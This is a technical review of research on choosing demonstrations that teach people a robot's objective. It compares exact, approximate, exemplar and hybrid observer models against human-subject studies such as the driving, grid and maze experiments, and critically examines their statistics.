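The readings differ once the person answers a question. Suppose she has seen the two-step detour, judges optimality perfectly, and now predicts that the robot will take a four-step detour. If she holds one hypothesis, it must be a cost of 5. If she held both 3 and 5, she may have picked an answer at random and still hold both. The filter treats her wrong answer as a constraint on her belief, much as it treats a demonstration. This treatment suits a person with one hypothesis better than a person with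 several.

Narayan taught the same kind of grid task to 39 people, 25 of whom had to explain their answers. Of those 25, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, and only two mainly copied earlier demonstrations. One participant, who knew the recharging station only as a green shape, reported "testing my theory of green's value". This sounds like someone with a single hypothesis in mind, but it is one remark, and the study did not measure how many hypotheses people considered.

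### The 2024 teaching study

Lee and colleagues built their filter into a teaching program and tested it online with 206 people. Each participant learned about two robots, the delivery robot and one that could save effort by picking up a skateboard or following a marked path. The skateboard task was meant to be harder because the skateboard's value depends on how far away it is and how far the robot has to go after picking it up.

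The researchers assigned participants to one of three conditions. In the open condition, people watched demonstrations that a program had selected beforehand using an earlier model from Lee's group, without a particle filter. The partial condition added a test after each lesson and showed people the correct route when they made a mistake. After a failed test, the full condition also gave people another demonstration aimed at their mistake, then another test. If they failed again, the tests and corrections continued until they answered correctly. The researchers matched the conditions so that the median participant had the same number of demonstrations and tests in each, 11 for the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboard robot.

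After the lessons, participants predicted the robot's route in six new environments, two each of low, medium and high difficulty. The main measure was regret, the reward that a predicted route loses compared with the robot's best one. Participants also rated their attention, how usable they found the lessons, whether each demonstration or test helped, and how well they understood the robot. The analysis excluded two people from the full condition, one who never failed a test and so saw no remedial lessons, and one who needed an unusually large number of them. This left 68 people in each condition.

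| Condition | Mean regret, both robots |
|---|---|
| Open: preselected demonstrations | 0.42 |
| Partial: also tests and feedback | 0.29 |
| Full: also remedial demonstrations and tests | 0.24 |

Regret was 43 percent lower in the full condition than in the open one, a statistically significant difference (p = .027). Most of the difference came from the skateboard task, where mean regret was 0.33 in the full condition and 0.62 in the open one. The partial condition did not differ significantly from either of the others.

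The ratings did not match the test results. People in the full condition did not report understanding the robots better or getting more help from the individual lessons. For the skateboard robot, people in the partial condition found the lessons less usable than people in the open condition did. Some people in the partial condition wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suggest that tests may be frustrating when they reveal a gap in understanding and no further teaching follows.

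The study is good evidence that the combined method works, but it doesn't show how much the observer model contributed. The full condition differed from the open one in having a particle filter, tests, corrections and remedial lessons, and any of these could have lowered regret. Practice with feedback helps people learn many things, whatever model the teacher has of them. Going by the averages alone, tests and feedback lowered regret from 0.42 to 0.29, about 70 percent of the improvement, though the lack of a significant difference makes this share very uncertain.

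No group received the same tests, corrections and number of remedial lessons but with examples chosen by a different observer model. A simple program that repeated an earlier demonstration of whatever the person got wrong might have done as well. Narayan's experiment compared three test formats and found no significant differences between them, but everyone in it saw the same demonstrations, so it doesn't settle the question.

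### Learners who recall only a few examples

A cleaner comparison comes from a simpler task. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, taught people to sort lines into two categories by length. Their learner does not hold hypotheses at all. It compares a new line with remembered examples and favors the category with more similar ones, which is known as exemplar-based reasoning. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the total similarities to the two categories, including a constant for background noise in memory, the probability that the learner answers A is

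$$P(A) = \frac{S_A^{\gamma}}{S_A^{\gamma} + S_B^{\gamma}}.$$

The parameter $\gamma$ indicates how much the learner retrieves from memory before answering. When the similarities are in a ratio of 3 to 2, a learner with $\gamma = 1$ answers A 60 percent of the time. Patil and colleagues fitted a value of 4.8 to data from an earlier experiment with people, and a learner with that value answers A 88 percent of the time. They used a value of 48 for a high-capacity learner, which answers A practically 100 percent of the time.

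They computed the best 20 training lines for each learner. For the limited learner, the program put all the examples of each category in one clump far from the boundary, so that memories of one category would seldom interfere with the other. For the high-capacity learner, many sets were equally good, because only the lines closest to the boundary mattered. They picked two of these sets, one with clumps near the boundary and one with lines spread outward from it, and also generated random sets. The table gives each learner's predicted error on new lines. The categories overlap, so the lowest error anyone could achieve is 21.6 percent.

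| Training lines | Limited recall | High capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread outward | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Clumps near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | 33.2% | 26.2% |

They then trained 600 people, each on one of these four kinds of set, and tested everyone on the same 60 lines. People did best after training on the lines chosen for the limited learner. Everyone had 20 training trials with feedback on each, so differences in the number of trials or in feedback can't explain why one computed set worked better than another, though they might in the study by Lee and colleagues.

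Clear examples suit an imperfect learner better than examples close to the boundary, which agrees with what Singla and colleagues found for images and with the doubled mud patches in the delivery world. The result also shows that a program with the wrong model will not necessarily choose badly. Under the high-capacity model, the spread-out lines and the clumps near the boundary are equally good, so a program that relies on it might pick either, and only the clumps would seriously harm a learner with limited recall.

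It is uncertain how far this carries over to robots. Remembering only a few examples differs from holding only a few hypotheses, although Sanborn and colleagues cite work showing that storing hypotheses and activating the relevant ones would be the same computation as storing examples. Sorting lines also takes no planning, whereas someone watching a delivery robot who remembers only that it avoided mud still has to work out what it would do on a new grid.

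### Sampling rewards with ValueWalk

Some recent work uses samples purely for computation. Moumita Choudhury, Shuwa Miura and Shlomo Zilberstein describe a program that picks demonstrations by sampling the rewards a user might believe in (in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). Unlike the program of Huang and colleagues, it doesn't need a fixed list of candidate objectives that includes the true one.

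The samples come from an algorithm called ValueWalk. Older sampling methods, such as Ramachandran and Amir's, have to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward function to calculate how good each action would be. ValueWalk samples these action values directly, so inference takes much less computation.

Given the true reward $R^*$ and samples $\tilde R_1, \dots, \tilde R_N$ of what the user may believe, the program scores an action $a$ in situation $s$ by

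$$\frac{P(a \mid s, R^*)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a \mid s, \tilde R_i)}.$$

The probabilities come from a soft likelihood applied to single actions. The score is high when an action is likely under the true reward but the user wouldn't expect it. If the samples represent her beliefs well, the score is also the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies her belief in the true reward. The program then searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total score, giving less weight to later actions.

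The delivery world illustrates how the score works if each choice of route counts as one action. A soft learner who has seen the two-step detour assigns the true mud cost a probability of 37 percent. Refusing the four-step detour scores 1.36 and would raise that probability to 51 percent. Repeating the two-step detour scores only 0.94, because that detour fits a mud cost of 5 even better than it fits the true cost.

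But the formula also gives a score of 1.20 to walking through the mud on the grid with the two-step detour, which the robot would never do. This score is higher than the correct route's because the learner, who thinks the robot is noisy, would take the mistake as a sign that the penalty for mud isn't so large. A designer who wants to show only real behavior would have to restrict the program to the robot's best actions.

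Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the method on a small grid with three goals of different value. They report that it produces a lower loss from acting on the inferred reward, and samples closer to the true reward, than baseline methods do, but they give no figures for the improvement. They leave studies with people and comparisons with existing machine-teaching methods to future work.

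## Testing the chosen examples on people

Researchers show people the chosen examples and measure what they learn, because only tests on people can show whether a teaching program's model of the learner is any good. Tests on simulated learners can show that the program works as its designers intended.

### Measuring what someone has learned

The easiest approach is to ask people how well they understand the robot. In the teaching study by Lee and colleagues, people rated their understanding at 3.9 out of 5 for the delivery robot and 3.3 for the skateboard robot, and they also predicted the delivery robot's behavior better. But the ratings reflected how hard the task was rather than how well the program had taught it, since they did not differ between teaching methods even though the predictions did.

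Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object to relying on such ratings, which can change with the wording of a question and with who answers it. They want researchers to measure what people can do, and they compare several tests. In the simplest, people predict the agent's next action. The answer is easy to check, but people might guess it, and one action reveals little about a task that takes hundreds. In another, people choose the agent's goal from a list. This comes closer to testing whether they understand the objective, but researchers must train a separate agent for every goal on the list and describe each goal in words. Describing the goals would be awkward for two delivery robots that differ only in whether the penalty for crossing mud is 3 or 5.

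A third test is to ask people what would have to change for the agent to act differently. For example, an observer of the delivery robot could say how long a detour would have to be before the robot walked through a mud patch instead. Her answer would come close to stating the penalty she has inferred for mud.

Most experiments on teaching a robot's objective test whether people can predict a whole trajectory in an environment they haven't seen. Huang and colleagues had people pick the car's trajectory from four options rather than drive as the car would, because people find it harder to drive like someone else than like themselves. However, someone guessing at random would be right a quarter of the time, and the difficulty depends on how closely the wrong options resemble the right one.

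Lee's group had people draw the robot's path on a grid. This makes a lucky guess much less likely, but it also tests planning, so someone who knows the weights can still draw the wrong path.

Drawn paths also need a score. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counted a path as right only if it was optimal, so a slightly suboptimal path scored the same as a very poor one. The later study by Lee and colleagues used regret, which distinguishes them. But regret measures how much reward a mistake loses, which doesn't show how wrong the underlying belief is. An observer who thinks mud carries a penalty of 5 will predict a four-step detour around one patch, for a regret of 1. The same belief gives a regret of 2 on a grid with two patches and an eight-step detour, and no regret on a grid with one patch and a two-step detour.

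People's scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of test environments. After being taught, a person might still believe any of several objectives. In the 2022 experiment, the researchers rated a test as hard if few of those objectives would lead her to the correct path. People drew the best path in 86 percent of the easy tests, 71 percent of the medium ones and 40 percent of the hard ones.

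Huang and colleagues also measured how sure people were. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how closely each of the four trajectories matched the car's driving style. The main measure, the confidence score, was a participant's confidence in the trajectory they picked, counted as positive if the pick was right and negative if it was wrong. A wrong answer therefore lowered the score less if the participant was unsure of it.

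This score combines accuracy with confidence, so a more accurate person can score lower. Someone who gets four of six tests right, always with a confidence of 3, averages 1.0, while someone who gets five right with a confidence of 1 averages 0.67. A person who guesses with a confidence of 4 can expect an average of −2, which she could raise to −0.5 by admitting that she has no idea and reporting a confidence of 1. A difference between two groups may therefore mean that one group predicted the car better, or that it was less sure of its wrong answers.

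All these tests can also miss forgetting if people take them right after the lesson. Narayan also looked at how well people retained a robot's policy over time. *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) examines whether a measure captures what researchers want it to.

### The driving study

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into six groups. One group saw the single example that the program had chosen for the exact learner, and the other five each saw the sequence it had chosen for one of the approximate learners. Nobody saw more than one sequence, because examples of the same objective would have interfered with one another.

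All the sequences showed the same car, whose objective did not make it overly cautious about keeping its distance from other vehicles. Participants watched the examples one at a time, in the order the program had selected them. At the end, the researchers asked which two goals the car could have had (merging right or driving straight on) and excluded the 30 people who answered wrongly. That left 161 participants, about 27 per group.

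The researchers chose six test environments, one for each strategy the car could use when merging into an occupied lane, coming up behind a slower car or being tailgated. In each environment, participants chose from four trajectories. Two showed the right strategy and two showed the wrong one, so someone who knew only which strategy the car would use still had to choose between two trajectories. The three wrong trajectories all had to score clearly worse than the right one under the car's objective, so that the four wouldn't look too similar.

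The researchers predicted that examples chosen for approximate learners would teach people better, but left open which model would do best. The model that did best was the learner that eliminates objectives using a tolerance on physical distance. People who saw the sequence chosen for this learner had significantly higher confidence scores than people who saw the example chosen for the exact learner (p = .025). The averages are published only in a chart whose axis runs from −2.5 to 1.5, so every group's average was far below the maximum of 7.

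Most of the other approximate models barely improved on the exact one. Models that measured misfit by physical distance did best on average and those that measured it by reward did worst, although the differences between the measures were not significant (p = .07). The reward-based models include the Boltzmann form, the most familiar soft learner. Models in which the learner only lowered the probability of objectives did very slightly worse than those in which it eliminated them, most noticeably with physical distance, but this difference was not significant either.

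Huang and colleagues offer three explanations. People may keep an objective in mind when the trajectory it would produce looks like the one they saw, regardless of how the two would score. They may also notice more than the strategy, such as how much of a gap a car leaves when it merges behind another. And keeping track of which objectives are possible may be easier than maintaining a probability for each. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and the study tested each measure of misfit with only one setting of its tolerance or sharpness.

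The researchers also report a puzzling statistic for the comparison of the measures, F(2,163) = 2.69. The error degrees of freedom, 163, should be smaller than the number of people in the analysis, but only 161 people remained across all six groups. Perhaps the researchers entered the strategy group twice, once under each update rule, because the two rules give the same learner there. If so, the test treated one group of people as two, and its p-value is unreliable.

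### Was the winner just lucky?

The researchers compared five approximate models, picked the one with the best results, and then used those same results to test it against the exact model. Picking the best of five groups this way usually overstates how well the chosen model works. The standard Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons that could have produced the finding, which raises it from .025 to .125. This is somewhat too strict because all five comparisons share the exact learner's group, but a correction that allows for this would probably still leave the p-value above .05.

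The winning sequences, chosen for learners who judge by physical distance, had also taught the widest range of other learners in the earlier simulations, so there was already some reason to expect them to do well with people. I would count this as only modest support for the model, because the researchers did not commit to it before seeing people's answers.

The p-value also accounts only for differences between people, because everyone in a group saw the same sequence of examples. A different objective, simulator or tolerance would have led the program to choose other examples, and the study can't show whether the same model would have done best with those.

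The number of examples also varied, from one for the exact learner's group to as many as eight for others. Huang and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more examples did better and found almost no correlation (r = .03). They conclude that quality matters more than quantity. But there were few groups, and those that saw different numbers of examples also saw different examples, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of the number. Giving every group the same number would be a better check.

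### Random examples and missing strategies

A follow-up experiment came close to this. The researchers recruited 33 more people, kept the 28 who passed the attention check, and showed them the car in eight randomly drawn environments, as if they had been riding along. No other group had seen more than eight, but two thirds of the simulator's environments (14,144 of 21,216) involve no interaction with the other vehicle, so a random set of eight contains fewer than three informative ones on average.

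To avoid an unusually good or bad draw, the researchers generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how strongly the exact learner would believe in the true objective after seeing them, and used the median one. This precaution probably achieved little, because the median sequence makes the exact learner completely certain. Every sequence ranked above it must do so too, so at least half of the 1,000 were tied for first, and the researchers could not use the ranking to identify which of these would be typical for a person.

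People taught with the best approximate model scored higher than people who saw the random examples, but the difference was not significant (p = .23). People seemed to learn less from the exact learner's single example than from the random examples.

For the exact learner, no sequence is better than the random one, so the random group also shows how people might do with eight examples that are optimal for that learner. People shown the best approximate model's examples did clearly better than people shown one such example, but not clearly better than people shown eight.

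Looking for an explanation, Huang and colleagues noticed that people did well on tests of strategies they had already seen. People who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than people who had seen neither. For example, someone who had watched the car merge behind other vehicles, but never ahead of them, tended to think it would always merge behind.

The researchers turned this into a count of "helpful" examples. A strategy's count is the number of examples that show it or, if none do, minus the number that show the opposite strategy. After three examples of merging behind and none of merging ahead, the count is 3 for merging behind and −3 for merging ahead. The counts correlated strongly with the groups' average confidence scores on the matching tests (r = .83).

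The correlation is striking, but the researchers devised the count after seeing the pattern, so the same data can't independently confirm it. Each data point is also a group's average on one test, and each group contributes six, so the points are not independent. The scoring also makes the effect larger, because a person who is sure that the car always merges behind will pick a wrong option with high confidence, which lowers her score more than a low-confidence guess would.

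It is less clear what the pattern implies about how people reason. Huang and colleagues take it as a sign that inferring an objective is only part of what people do. People may also learn the robot's behavior directly, consider a richer set of features, or predict the strategy before the exact trajectory. The first possibility led to a hybrid observer model, which the next section compares with people's answers.

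But one-sided examples can also mislead someone who only infers an objective. In the delivery world, seeing the robot take the two-step detour raises the exact learner's probability that it will take a four-step detour from one third to one half. The robot won't take the four-step detour, so one correct example has made her prediction worse. The finding that people can do worse after seeing one strategy is therefore evidence against the particular models in the study, which had treated these sequences as good lessons, but not by itself against inverse planning.

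### Adding coverage

In driving, small differences between trajectories can reveal the weights to a modeled learner who has seen only one of the two strategies. The delivery world largely avoids this problem because a program has to show both strategies to establish both a lower and an upper bound on the mud penalty.

Huang and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards coverage, meaning at least one example of every strategy. The program now looks for the examples that maximize

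$$P(w^* \mid \xi^*_{E_1}, \dots, \xi^*_{E_n}) + \lambda \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}[\text{at least one example shows strategy } c].$$

The first part is the modeled learner's belief in the true weights, as before. The sum counts how many strategies the examples show. While another example can still raise the learner's belief noticeably, $\lambda$ is 0 and the program selects examples as before. Once no example can do so, $\lambda$ becomes 1 and the program adds an example of each missing strategy, choosing the most informative one according to the observer model.

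The researchers tested this with 63 new participants and kept 53. One group saw the best approximate model's sequence with coverage added. The other saw one randomly chosen environment for each of eight strategies: the six from the tests, plus merging and driving straight on when no other car is in the way. The table shows the reported p-values for the main comparisons of confidence scores in both experiments.

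| Examples | Compared with | p |
|---|---|---|
| Best approximate model | Exact learner's example | .025 |
| Best approximate model | Random | .23 |
| Random with coverage | Random | .159 |
| Best approximate model with coverage | Random | .049 |

The combination of model and coverage did best of the four groups in this second analysis and was the only one to significantly beat random examples. Even this result is fragile, because it is one of three comparisons with the same random group, and a Bonferroni correction would raise its p-value from .049 to about .15. Huang and colleagues note that the result is significant only without correcting for multiple hypotheses.

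They also report a marginal overall benefit of coverage, F(1,107) = 1.82, p = .07. These numbers are inconsistent, because an F of 1.82 with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .18. A t statistic of 1.82 would give .07, so the researchers may have printed a t value as an F. Huang repeats these numbers in the thesis. If 1.82 is an F value, the evidence for an overall effect of coverage is weak.

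These comparisons don't show that the observer model contributes anything. The researchers infer that it does because coverage with the model significantly beat the random group, while coverage with random examples did not. But the p-values were just below .05 with the model and .159 with random examples, a difference that can easily arise when the two coverage groups hardly differ. The direct test would compare those two groups with each other, and the published results don't include it.

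The null results are no more conclusive than the positive ones. With just under 30 people in each group, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a change in teaching examples. Coverage alone, or the model alone, could help a useful amount without this study detecting it.

Coverage is still a sensible precaution for a designer. It adds only a few examples, and a passenger who has seen a car both give way and cut in is less likely to assume that it always does one or the other. However, someone has to define the strategies first, which was easy for a simulated highway with one other car but would be harder for a robot whose behavior doesn't fall into obvious types.

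### Later comparisons

No one appears to have repeated the driving study. Huang and colleagues' 2019 journal version and Huang's thesis add simulations and a new observer model, but the thesis reports the same human experiments and statistics. As of late 2026, no later experiment appears to have compared teaching people a robot's objective with examples chosen for an exact learner and with examples chosen for an approximate one, while keeping everything else the same.

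*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the closest experiment, with 216 people and three kinds of grid task. The baseline method compared each example with single-action departures from the robot's path, while the new method compared it with the paths a person might expect. Both methods assumed a learner who rules out any weights that violate the resulting constraints, rather than one who only considers them less likely. But the comparison was better controlled than in the driving study, because everyone saw the same number of examples and, in theory, both sets narrowed down the weights equally far.

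Overall, the two methods taught people about equally well (p = .49). The difference depended on the difficulty of the test:

| Tests | Baseline method | Method based on the person's expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% correct | 83% correct |
| Hard | 37% correct | 44% correct |

Both differences were significant, though the one on hard tests was barely so (p = .048). Modeling people's expectations would have looked harmful in a study with only easy tests and helpful in one with only hard tests. People also reported more mental effort with the new method and replayed its examples slightly more often. The researchers suspect that the first examples departed too far from what people expected. Their program always chose the most informative example available, which may be too much for a beginner.

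The same experiment tested whether introducing features in stages helps, and found no overall effect. Staging did seem to help on easy tests for people taught with the new method, who got 91 percent right with staging and 75 percent without. But people failed more than half of the hard tests, whatever they had seen. Narayan describes an apparent limit on how well people come to understand nuanced policies, even after several kinds of help.

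The later studies by Lee and colleagues and by Narayan don't fill the gap, because neither varied the observer model by itself. The fairest direct comparison of exact and soft learners is still the older one by Singla and colleagues, which used image labels. It compared groups that had seen the same number of examples, so that number can't explain the soft learner's advantage (p = .05 for the invented insects and .002 for the woodpeckers). However, the insect result rests on only four pairs of group averages. The 780 workers formed 13 groups of 60, one untaught and the others covering four lesson lengths for each of three teaching methods, and the test compared groups at matching lengths.

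## Fitting and comparing observer models against people's answers

The driving study judged each observer model by how well the examples chosen using it taught people. Researchers can also judge a model by how well it predicts what people conclude from any set of examples, and a model can do well on one measure but poorly on the other.

Suppose people watch the delivery robot with a sharpness of 1, but the teaching program assumes 0.5. The program can show them either the original pair of examples, with one mud patch and detours of two and four steps, or the doubled pair, with two patches and detours of four and eight. It picks the doubled pair, as it would with the right sharpness, so the error doesn't change what people learn. But the program predicts that they will end up 51 percent sure of the true mud cost, when they will actually be 77 percent sure.

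The reverse can happen because a teaching program searches for the examples its model scores highest. If the model scores a few examples too highly, the search will tend to find them. A model that was right about 99 percent of the environments in the driving simulator would still be wrong about 212 of them, and the program might choose all its examples from those. Good average accuracy on ordinary examples therefore doesn't guarantee good teaching, so researchers also have to check the model's predictions on the examples the program selects.

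### From beliefs to answers

People can't report their beliefs about weights, so a model has to predict something they can report, such as which route they expect the robot to take. For a given sharpness $\beta$, the model first computes the person's belief in each set of weights after the examples she saw. It then averages over these beliefs to predict her answer in a new environment $E$:

$$P(\xi \mid E, \beta) = \sum_w P(\xi \mid w, E)\; P(w \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n, \beta).$$

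If she answers questions about environments $E_1, \dots, E_m$ with the routes $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the likelihood of her answers is

$$L(\beta) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(a_t \mid E_t, \beta).$$

The fitted sharpness is the value of $\beta$ that makes $L$ largest for that person.

Suppose someone sees the original pair of examples, then answers ten questions about grids with two mud patches in the way. On some grids the detour takes four steps, so the robot should go around unless the penalty for mud is 1. On the others it takes eight steps, so the robot should walk through unless the penalty is 5. She gets nine right.

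| Sharpness | Chance of a right answer | Likelihood of her ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.011 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.020 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.038 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.015 |

The best fit is a sharpness of about 2.2, at which the model expects her to be right nine times out of ten.

This calculation assumes that she gives each answer as often as she believes it, and decides afresh on every question. If she always gave the answer she found more probable, she would get every question right at any sharpness, and the model would need some carelessness to explain her one mistake. If she held a single hypothesis, as in the win-stay, lose-sample theory, she would use it for every question, and the likelihood would be

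$$\sum_w P(w \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n, \beta) \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(a_t \mid w, E_t).$$

The order of the sum and the product makes a large difference. Suppose someone with a sharpness of 1 answers four questions of each kind, and always says that the robot will go around. If she decides afresh on each question, these eight answers have a probability of about 0.1 percent. If she settled on one hypothesis after the examples, the probability is 24 percent, which is her chance of having settled on a mud cost of 5. So even a few answers from one person can be strong evidence about how she uses her beliefs.

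### Checking that the fit means something

Six test questions, the number in the driving study, are too few to fit a sharpness to one person, at least if each question has only two possible answers, as in the delivery world. Someone with a true sharpness of 1 has a 19 percent chance of getting all six right, which makes the fitted sharpness infinite, and a 45 percent chance of getting four or fewer right, which makes it zero. Asking more questions helps, as does using a hierarchical model, which estimates how sharpness varies across the group and pulls extreme individual estimates toward the typical value.

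More questions of the same kind won't separate imprecision from carelessness, though. A person who is wrong one time in ten might have a sharpness of 2.2, or she might infer the objective perfectly and guess on a fifth of the questions. Clearer examples would distinguish the two, because after the doubled pair the imprecise observer's error rate would fall to about 1 percent while the careless observer's would stay at 10 percent.

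Researchers can find such problems before recruiting anyone by simulating people with known parameters and fitting the models to the simulated answers. Parameter recovery checks whether the fitted values are close to the true ones. For a confusion matrix, researchers generate answers from each model, fit all the models to them, and count how often the comparison identifies the correct model. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, introduce beginners to relating models to data in this field. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports unusually clean results from 200 simulated data sets. In its best model, the true and recovered values of the two parameters correlated at .948 and .996, and the comparison identified every model correctly from that model's simulated data.

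The delivery world would fail this test for some models, because an observer who notices only strategies reaches the same conclusions there as the exact learner. Collecting more answers about one-patch grids like these could not show which kind of learner a person is, so a researcher would need a setting such as driving, where the two learners disagree.

Models also differ in how many adjustable parameters they have, and a model with more parameters can fit noise in the data. Researchers can remove this advantage by comparing models on answers left out of the fitting, and they should choose those answers to match what they want to predict. Leaving out a few answers per person tests whether a model can predict a person's other answers after the same examples. Designers of a teaching program need to predict how people will respond to examples that nobody has tried yet, so they should leave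 out all the answers from people who saw certain sequences of examples and test whether the model predicts them.

### What an average can hide

Fitting one sharpness to a group's average answers is easier than fitting a separate one to each person, but the result may not describe anyone in the group. Suppose half the people watching the delivery robot have a sharpness of 4, and the other half learn nothing from examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the two-patch questions.

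| | After the original pair | After the doubled pair |
|---|---|---|
| People with a sharpness of 4 | 98% | 100% |
| People who learn nothing | 67% | 67% |
| Actual average | 82% | 83% |
| Model with a single sharpness of 1.5 | 82% | 95% |

After the original pair, the single-sharpness model fits the average perfectly. But it predicts that clearer examples will raise accuracy by 13 points, and they will raise it by only about one. This is because the sharp observers have almost nothing left to learn, and the others need something besides examples, perhaps an explanation of what they are watching. A designer who saw only the averages would mistakenly work on making the examples clearer.

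In a related kind of learning, averages have hidden distinct groups of people. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people choose between two tokens. People could learn which one was more valuable from their own rewards or by watching a better-informed player. When the two sources pointed to different tokens, people followed the other player on average 51.5 percent of the time in one study (126 people) and 49.3 percent in another (493 people). Although these averages were close to even, models fitted to each person showed five groups: some people shifted between learning from rewards and learning from the other player according to which was more reliable at the time, some mixed the two in fixed proportions, some relied only on their own rewards, some only on the other player, and some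 weren't learning at all. Charpentier and colleagues object to the usual practice of picking one winning model and applying it to everyone.

### Inferring the goals of moving dots

The best-known comparison of this kind is the maze study by Baker and colleagues. Participants watched a dot move across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, and were told that it was a member of an intelligent alien species heading for a goal. The map showed three possible goals, A, B and C, and a wall in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The dot left a trail so that participants didn't have to remember its path. At certain points the animation paused, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

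The researchers compared three inverse-planning models that differed in what goals the dot could have. In the simplest, the dot had one fixed goal, and any detour counted as noise. In the changing-goal model, it could switch to another goal on the way. In the subgoal model, it could visit some other place before heading to its goal. The researchers also tested a simple heuristic that used only the dot's latest move and predicted the goal it had moved toward. The table shows how strongly each model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings. A form of cross-validation kept the more flexible models from having a built-in advantage.

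| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the current goal (16 people, 99 animations) | .82 | .97 | .93 | .96 |
| Judge an earlier goal (16 people, 95 animations) | .57 | .95 | .58 | .91 |
| Predict a path from a new starting point (23 people) | −.03 | .54 | .96 | .54 |

In the first task, the heuristic matched people's answers almost as well as the best model did, because most paths led fairly directly to one goal and any sensible rule would identify it. Their predictions differed on a few animations in which the dot moved around a wall that had a gap. A dot heading for B would have taken the shortcut through the gap. Once the dot was past the wall, its latest move fitted A and B equally well, and the heuristic gave them about equal probability. People rated A nearly twice as likely, as the inverse-planning models predicted, so they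 were taking into account the earlier shortcut that the dot hadn't used. A high overall correlation can therefore be poor evidence for a model if its rivals make the same predictions on most of the questions.

The third task is closest to learning a robot's objective, because people had to generalize. They saw up to four paths to one marked goal and then rated which of two paths the alien would take from a new starting point. One path led straight to the goal and the other made a detour through an intermediate square. People expected the detour if earlier paths had deviated to pass through that square, and expected it more strongly the larger the deviation. They didn't expect it if a wall explained the bend in the earlier paths. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct path. The changing-goal model attributed each detour to a change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes.

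Different models matched people's ratings best in different tasks. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because people infer the kind of goal as well as the goal itself. They calculated how well each model explained the dots' movements, without using people's ratings, and in each task the model that explained the movements best also matched the ratings best. If people do the same with robots, they may revise what kind of objective they think the robot has, whereas the models in the driving study assume that they revise only its weights.

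The best-fitting sharpness also varied, from 2 in the first task to 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The researchers suggest it was lower in the second task because they had told people that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go, and that judging an earlier moment may also have been harder. They suggest it was higher in the third because the paths were less erratic. A tenfold range within one simple maze world suggests that a designer can't measure people's sharpness once and reuse it for another robot or even another set of instructions.

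These correlations are very high, but they describe averages over about 20 people from the MIT subject pool, so they don't show whether each person reasoned as the model did. The participants also had an easier problem than a passenger in a self-driving car. They only had to work out a dot's destination and any intermediate stops, while a passenger has to infer how a car weighs five features against one another.

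### Objectives, remembered examples, or both

Huang later compared observer models with people's ratings of each trajectory in the driving experiments. Huang averaged the ratings over everyone who had seen the same examples, then correlated them with the probability that each model assigned to the trajectory. The five approximate models all did about equally badly, with correlations from .34 to .40, so the best of them accounted for only 16 percent of the variation in the averaged ratings.

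The five models were within .06 of one another at predicting people's answers, but examples chosen with one of them had taught people noticeably better than examples chosen with most of the others. The difference in teaching may have been partly luck, or that model may have picked clear examples that suited people for reasons it didn't represent.

People had also done badly when they had seen the car use only the opposite strategy. To account for this, Huang tried an exemplar-based model, the kind that Patil and colleagues used for sorting lines:

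$$P_{\text{ex}}(\xi \mid E) \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_E(E, E_i)\; g_T(\xi, \xi^*_{E_i}).$$

The term $g_E$ is 1 if the new environment belongs to the same class as a remembered one, such as merging into an occupied lane, and 0 otherwise. The term $g_T$ is 0 if the two trajectories use different strategies. Otherwise, it should increase as the trajectories get closer together. The thesis defines it in this case as the distance between them, which would have the opposite effect, so this is probably a mistake in the text. This model's predictions had a correlation of .40 with the ratings, matching the best of the objective-based models.

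Huang then combined the two kinds of prediction by taking the smaller one for each trajectory:

$$P_{\text{hybrid}}(\xi \mid E) \;\propto\; \min\big(P_{\text{obj}}(\xi \mid E),\; P_{\text{ex}}(\xi \mid E)\big).$$

Here $P_{\text{obj}}$ is the prediction from the inferred objective. The hybrid model describes a cautious observer who expects a trajectory only if it makes sense under the objective and resembles something she has seen.

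In the delivery world, suppose an observer with a sharpness of 1 has seen only the two-step detour. On a new grid, the detour around one mud patch takes six steps. Walking through the mud is the best route under all three of her candidate costs, so her inferred objective favors it. But she has never seen the robot enter mud, so suppose her remembered examples give this route a probability of only 5 percent.

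| Route | From the objective | From examples | Smaller of the two | Hybrid, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the mud | 85% | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Around it | 15% | 95% | 15% | 75% |

The observer expects the robot to go around the mud, although her beliefs about its objective suggest it would walk through. With Huang's settings, an unseen strategy gets zero from the examples, so she would be certain of the detour. After seeing the robot walk through mud once, she would no longer rule it out. A program that used the hybrid as its learner would therefore benefit from showing every strategy, even without the separate coverage term that Huang and colleagues added.

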